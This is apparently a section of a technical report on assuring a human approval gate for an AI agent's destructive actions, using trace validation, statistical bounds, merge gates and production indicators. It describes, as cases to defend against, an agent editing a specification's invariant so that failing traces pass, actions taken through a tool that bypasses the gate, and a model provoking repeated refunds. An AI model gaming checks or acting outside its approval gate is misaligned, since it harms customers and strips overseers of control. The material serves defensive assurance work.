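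Even when the hashes match, the approval may no longer make sense, for example because order 123 shipped while the request was waiting. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, where the data could change between the agent's decision and the write. One safeguard allowed a write only if the record still had the version number that the agent had read. When the safeguard took this number from the model's proposal, it let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions, because models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. When the runtime recorded the number itself, no unsafe writes got through. The runtime, never the model, should likewise supply the hashes.

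A developer changes the runtime to repeat any call that gets no reply within ten seconds. The order system cancels order 123 and refunds the customer, but the reply gets lost. The runtime repeats the call, and the customer receives a second refund.

The main claim is still true, because a person approved this cancellation. As in the first section, only trace validation can detect the second `Execute`, and here it needs a log statement inside the code that repeats the call. If the statement is outside that code, the log contains one execution, however many attempts there were. The company should also add a claim that each approved call takes effect at most once, since a double refund does harm that the original case doesn't cover.

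The usual repair is to send the same identifier with every attempt, so the order system can detect a repeat and ignore it. The trace specification then needs a rule that treats the second attempt as a stuttering step. That rule is safe only while the order system stores the identifiers.

Another team gives the agent a reporting tool that can send any request to the order system, including cancellations, without going through the approval gate. When the agent cancels an order with this tool, the runtime doesn't log the cancellation. TLC still accepts the log because every step in it is correct. Adding fields to the log or improving the monitor wouldn't reveal the cancellation.

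An engineer can find these cancellations by comparing the log with a record that the runtime doesn't write. The order system has one:

| Cancelled order | Account in the order system's records | `Execute` in the runtime's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | agent | yes | match |
| 131 | agent | no | cancellation outside the gate |
| 140 | employee | no | not made by the agent |

The comparison works only if agents and employees have separate accounts. Giving only the gate's code an account that can cancel orders would also help, because the reporting tool's request would then fail. In the summer of 2026, an independent record of this kind helped the AI Security Institute notice, from unusual data transfers, that models under test were acting outside their permitted limits, CyberScoop reported.

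Two checks that read the same log are not independent in this sense. Huang similarly treats evaluation sources that share their labels as one source of evidence.

**A loosened specification.** Trace validation has rejected the runs with rewritten arguments, and an AI agent has the task of making them pass. It adds an action that lets the arguments of an approved call change. TLC then finds the four-step counterexample from the first section, so the agent also edits the property:

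```
NoUnapprovedRun ==
    \A i \in Ids, a \in Destructive :
        <<i, a>> \in runs =>
            \E b \in Args : <<i, b>> \in approvals
```

The property used to require an approval for the executed arguments `a`, but now an approval of the same call with any arguments `b` is enough. TLC succeeds and the traces match. The conformance claim is true again, because the runtime behaves as the new specification describes. But the requirement claim is false, because the company never wanted an approval for order 123 to cover order 124. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that even the best model checker gives false assurance if the specification has the wrong meaning.

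This is the overfitted repair described in the section on AI-written specifications, but with the invariant loosened too. A team can guard against it by keeping a collection of traces that the specification must always reject, including one in which the runtime cancels order 124 after an approval for order 123. If an edited specification accepts any of these traces, the edit needs an explanation. The agent must not be able to edit the collection.

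### How much a clean record proves

Suppose engineers validate the traces of *n* runs and find no mismatch. If each run has the same probability *p* of a mismatch and the runs are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. With a higher *p*, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. In numbers:

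| Clean runs | Upper bound | Faulty sessions per million, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even 3,000 clean runs are compatible with 1,000 faulty sessions in a million, though the true number may be zero.

Treating dependent runs as independent makes the bound too low. In Huang's example, a customer-service agent never broke a certain rule in 456 recorded runs. If those runs were independent, the bound would be about 0.7%. But they cover only 114 tasks, each attempted four times. Repeated attempts at a task tend to go the same way, so Huang counts 114 tasks and gets a bound of 2.6%.

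The bound also applies only to the version that produced the runs. Suppose a runtime handles 500 sessions a day and its developers release a new version every six days. Each version is replaced just as it reaches 3,000 runs, so the bound never falls below 0.1%. To carry over runs from an old version, the developers would have to argue that the change doesn't affect the approval gate. The CCF team got this sort of judgement wrong with its first fix for *Commit advance for previous term*, which passed every test.

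Adaptive agents cause a different problem, because the calculation assumes that future sessions resemble the recorded ones and that no one is looking for the fault. In late 2026, the AI Security Institute tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it formed and tested hypotheses and built its own tools. A model that works like this could find out that a slow reply makes the runtime repeat a refund, and then cause slow replies on purpose. Ordinary sessions, in which the refund repeats once in 100,000 runs, would give no warning of this. If the agent also keeps notes between sessions, a single discovery can affect every later session.

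A team should use statistics only where it has nothing better. It can rerun generated tests on every new version to check how the runtime decides whether a call needs approval. It then needs the statistical bound only for late answers, restarts and simultaneous calls, where no one can test every order of events.

### Evidence for what is actually running

The first step in detecting drift is to attach each piece of evidence to the exact system it came from. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a safety case identify the system and model versions, the tools and the authority structure (who may decide what). For the approval gate, the record should also include the specification, the constants used with TLC, the trace specification and the permission rules. The runtime can compute a single hash of its code and settings at startup and write it at the top of each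 log. If the hash isn't on the list of checked versions, the evidence doesn't apply.

The hash must come from the settings in force, since these can differ from what the engineers intended. In a recent example, Zero Energy, the network took five months to design, build and secure, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. But a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as attackers with a foothold in the network.

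A design review can't catch a mistake that exists only in the running system. Because of the error, the results are still evidence of what the models can do from a foothold inside the network, but weaker evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. The institute disclosed the error, and the next version of the test will cover the two starting points separately.

A similar error at Irregular, a company that runs security tests of AI models, gave models access to the internet. The company's chief executive said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed the problem the same day (EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026)).

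Attempting the forbidden action is a more direct test than reading the settings. Before a cyber test, a script on the models' starting machine could try to connect to the systems that should be out of reach. An agent runtime could propose cancelling a dummy order each time it starts, and serve customers only if the call stops and waits for approval.

### Checks before each merge

A merge gate runs automatic checks on a proposed change and blocks it if they fail. CCF's pipeline does this with trace validation. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a merge gate that checks a program's structure instead. Each part of the program has a specification file that lists what the part must provide, which other parts it may use and which source files belong to it. The gate compares these declarations with the import statements that source files use to refer to one another. It blocks the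 merge if a part uses another without declaring it, or if a source file belongs to no part. It uses no language model, so the same change always gets the same result.

This gate might catch the reporting tool if the tool's code imports the order system's library. But in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026), an AI agent can add the missing declaration in the same change, and the gate then accepts the change without asking a person. A company would therefore need another rule about who may use the library. If the tool sends its requests through a shell command, the gate has no import to check.

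The gate also can't detect the rewritten arguments, because the new code may import nothing. In the original design, a promised behaviour without a test causes only a warning. The implementation is stricter, in that a part counts as "verified" only if it has passed its tests, and any later change cancels that status. Developers must then rerun the tests, but the tests may not compare the arguments.

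Grabowski's treatment of loosened specifications is more useful here. A program can't determine from the text whether an edited invariant has become stricter or weaker, so the gate treats every edit to an invariant as a breaking change. If other parts depend on the invariant, or someone has marked the part as protected, the edited part can't become "verified" until the change is accepted. Only a person can accept a change to a protected part. An AI agent can request an exemption from a rule, but a person has to grant it, and the gate blocks further changes after it expires.

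Grabowski has tried the system only on small tasks, and its specifications are structured text without a model checker. For the approval gate, a team could combine the system's rule about invariants with TLC, the generated tests, trace validation and the collection of traces that must fail.

### Counting what the traces cover

A large number of clean runs may include only a few that tested anything important. If only 5% of 3,000 sessions include a destructive call, the upper bound for those 150 sessions is 2%, twenty times the bound for all sessions. A team should therefore count how often each action occurs in the traces, and count the two conditions of `Execute` separately, because approved calls and harmless calls take different routes through the code.

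In Huang's recordings, one of the 20 rules applied in all 456 runs, but another applied in only 32. That rule forbids the agent to restore a phone line once it has seen that the contract has ended, and the agent broke it in 30 of the 32 runs. Huang's method accepts a test result as evidence only if the rule applied in a minimum number of runs. For an approval gate, the team should also set minimum numbers for restarts while an approval is pending, lost replies and revised proposals, and write tests for any of these events that don't occur often enough on their own.

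### Indicators in production

Tests before release miss situations that occur only with real customers. UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking the safety case in operation with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured value with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but staying below it doesn't prove the claim is true.

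Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, and leading indicators are meant to give a warning before it does. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. For the approval gate, a company could start with these (the thresholds are only examples):

| Indicator | Threshold | What it tests | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations by the agent without an approval | 0 | main claim | lagging |
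| Production traces that TLC rejects | 0 | conformance | leading |
| Sessions with an unchecked version or configuration | 0 | conformance | leading |
| Time since the last comparison with the order system | 1 hour | routing | leading |
| Approvals given in under two seconds | 5% | assumption that reviewers read requests | leading |

The last row concerns an assumption that no specification of the runtime can establish. If a reviewer approves everything immediately, the main claim still holds, but the approval step is useless.

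UL 4600 also requires developers to record which version of a component each measurement comes from, and to consider whether a software update makes new indicators necessary. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes marking which claims depend on each monitored assumption. If a monitor detects that an assumption is false, the tools can reopen the claims that depend on it without a review of the whole case.

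### Testing the checker

A checker that never reports a mismatch may be broken, like the TLC run at etcd that explored a single state. Engineers can test it by planting faults in a copy of the runtime that uses dummy orders. They could start with the four changes above, a missing approval check, and a log parser that skips lines. Each fault should be reported by the check meant to detect it.

The results also affect the statistical bound. If the checker detects a faulty run with probability *d*, then *n* clean results give an upper bound of about 3/(*n* × *d*). With a checker that misses half of the faulty runs, 3,000 clean results are consistent with up to 2,000 faulty sessions in a million. Estimating *d* takes many planted faults. A checker that detects 20 out of 20 might still miss up to 14% of such faults, by the same calculation as before. Real faults may also be harder to detect than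 planted ones, since people tend to plant faults they already understand.

Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that test the other indicators, so that engineers can learn from faults nobody planted. One of these raises an alarm when a loss occurs without warning from the lower levels of the safety case. For example, a customer may complain about an unapproved cancellation although every trace passed and the records matched. The engineers then have to repair the runtime and find out why the checks missed the fault.

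### When to suspend the claim

A company should decide in advance what happens when a check fails. Otherwise the engineers have to decide under pressure, with a customer waiting and a plausible explanation at hand. In UL 4600's field, the possible responses range from lower speeds to grounding an entire fleet. An agent can lose individual abilities in the same way:

- If the version or configuration is unknown, the runtime switches off the cancellation tool for that session.
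- If TLC rejects a production trace, the tool stays off for everyone until an engineer has found the cause. If the cause is in the specification, someone responsible for the requirement has to accept the edit.
- If the order system contains a cancellation that the runtime didn't log, the company withdraws the agent's access to the order system. Switching off the tool wouldn't be enough, because the cancellation came by an unknown route.
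- If the checker misses a planted fault, all its results since its last successful test lose their value as evidence.

Missing evidence should have the same effect as a failed check. If the comparison with the order system hasn't run for a day, the routing claim has no current support, even though no alarm has gone off.

Ratiu and colleagues list objections to relying on such rules. The indicators may miss many violations, there may be too little time between the warning and the harm, and the response may be too weak. The company can gain some time by making harm reversible. If the order system waits an hour before carrying out an agent's cancellations, a comparison every half hour can catch unapproved ones before they take effect.

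### Costs and objections

Each check takes the computer little time. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a database write that also checked the conditions for the action took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. Blocking safe actions can be a much bigger problem. The safeguard based on the runtime's own version numbers stopped every unsafe write in the main test, but it also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after the data changed. The safeguard that checked the actual conditions blocked none of these safe actions, but it missed all five additional hazards that its conditions didn't cover. A company therefore has to choose between a crude check that blocks many safe actions and a precise one that depends on a complete list of conditions.

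Staff time is probably the largest expense. Someone has to investigate mismatches, review edits to the specification and handle cancellations while the tool is off. If false alarms are frequent, employees may start to approve exemptions without reading them, or switch off the checks. A small company whose agent only looks up delivery dates wouldn't need most of this. The effort makes more sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and a company can limit the specification and checks to those.

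A more basic objection is that most agent failures lie outside the runtime. Huang's 456 recordings were made with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The benchmark counted 231 of the runs as failures, and further checks raised the number of suspicious runs to 407. A gate for the rule about ended contracts would have stopped the forbidden step in 30 of them. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then sold them more data for $2, which broke none of the rules. These checks looked at the agent's behaviour and not for runtime faults, so they don't measure how common each kind of failure is, but they do show that an agent can do many things wrong even when its runtime works perfectly.

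*Toward Safe LLM Agents* therefore advises companies not to rely only on checks of individual actions. The safety case for the approval gate would be one branch of a case for the whole agent, alongside branches about the quality of its decisions and the information it gives. If the four claims in the gate's safety case hold, even a manipulated agent can't cancel an order without a person's approval, but it can still request the wrong cancellation and the reviewer can approve it.
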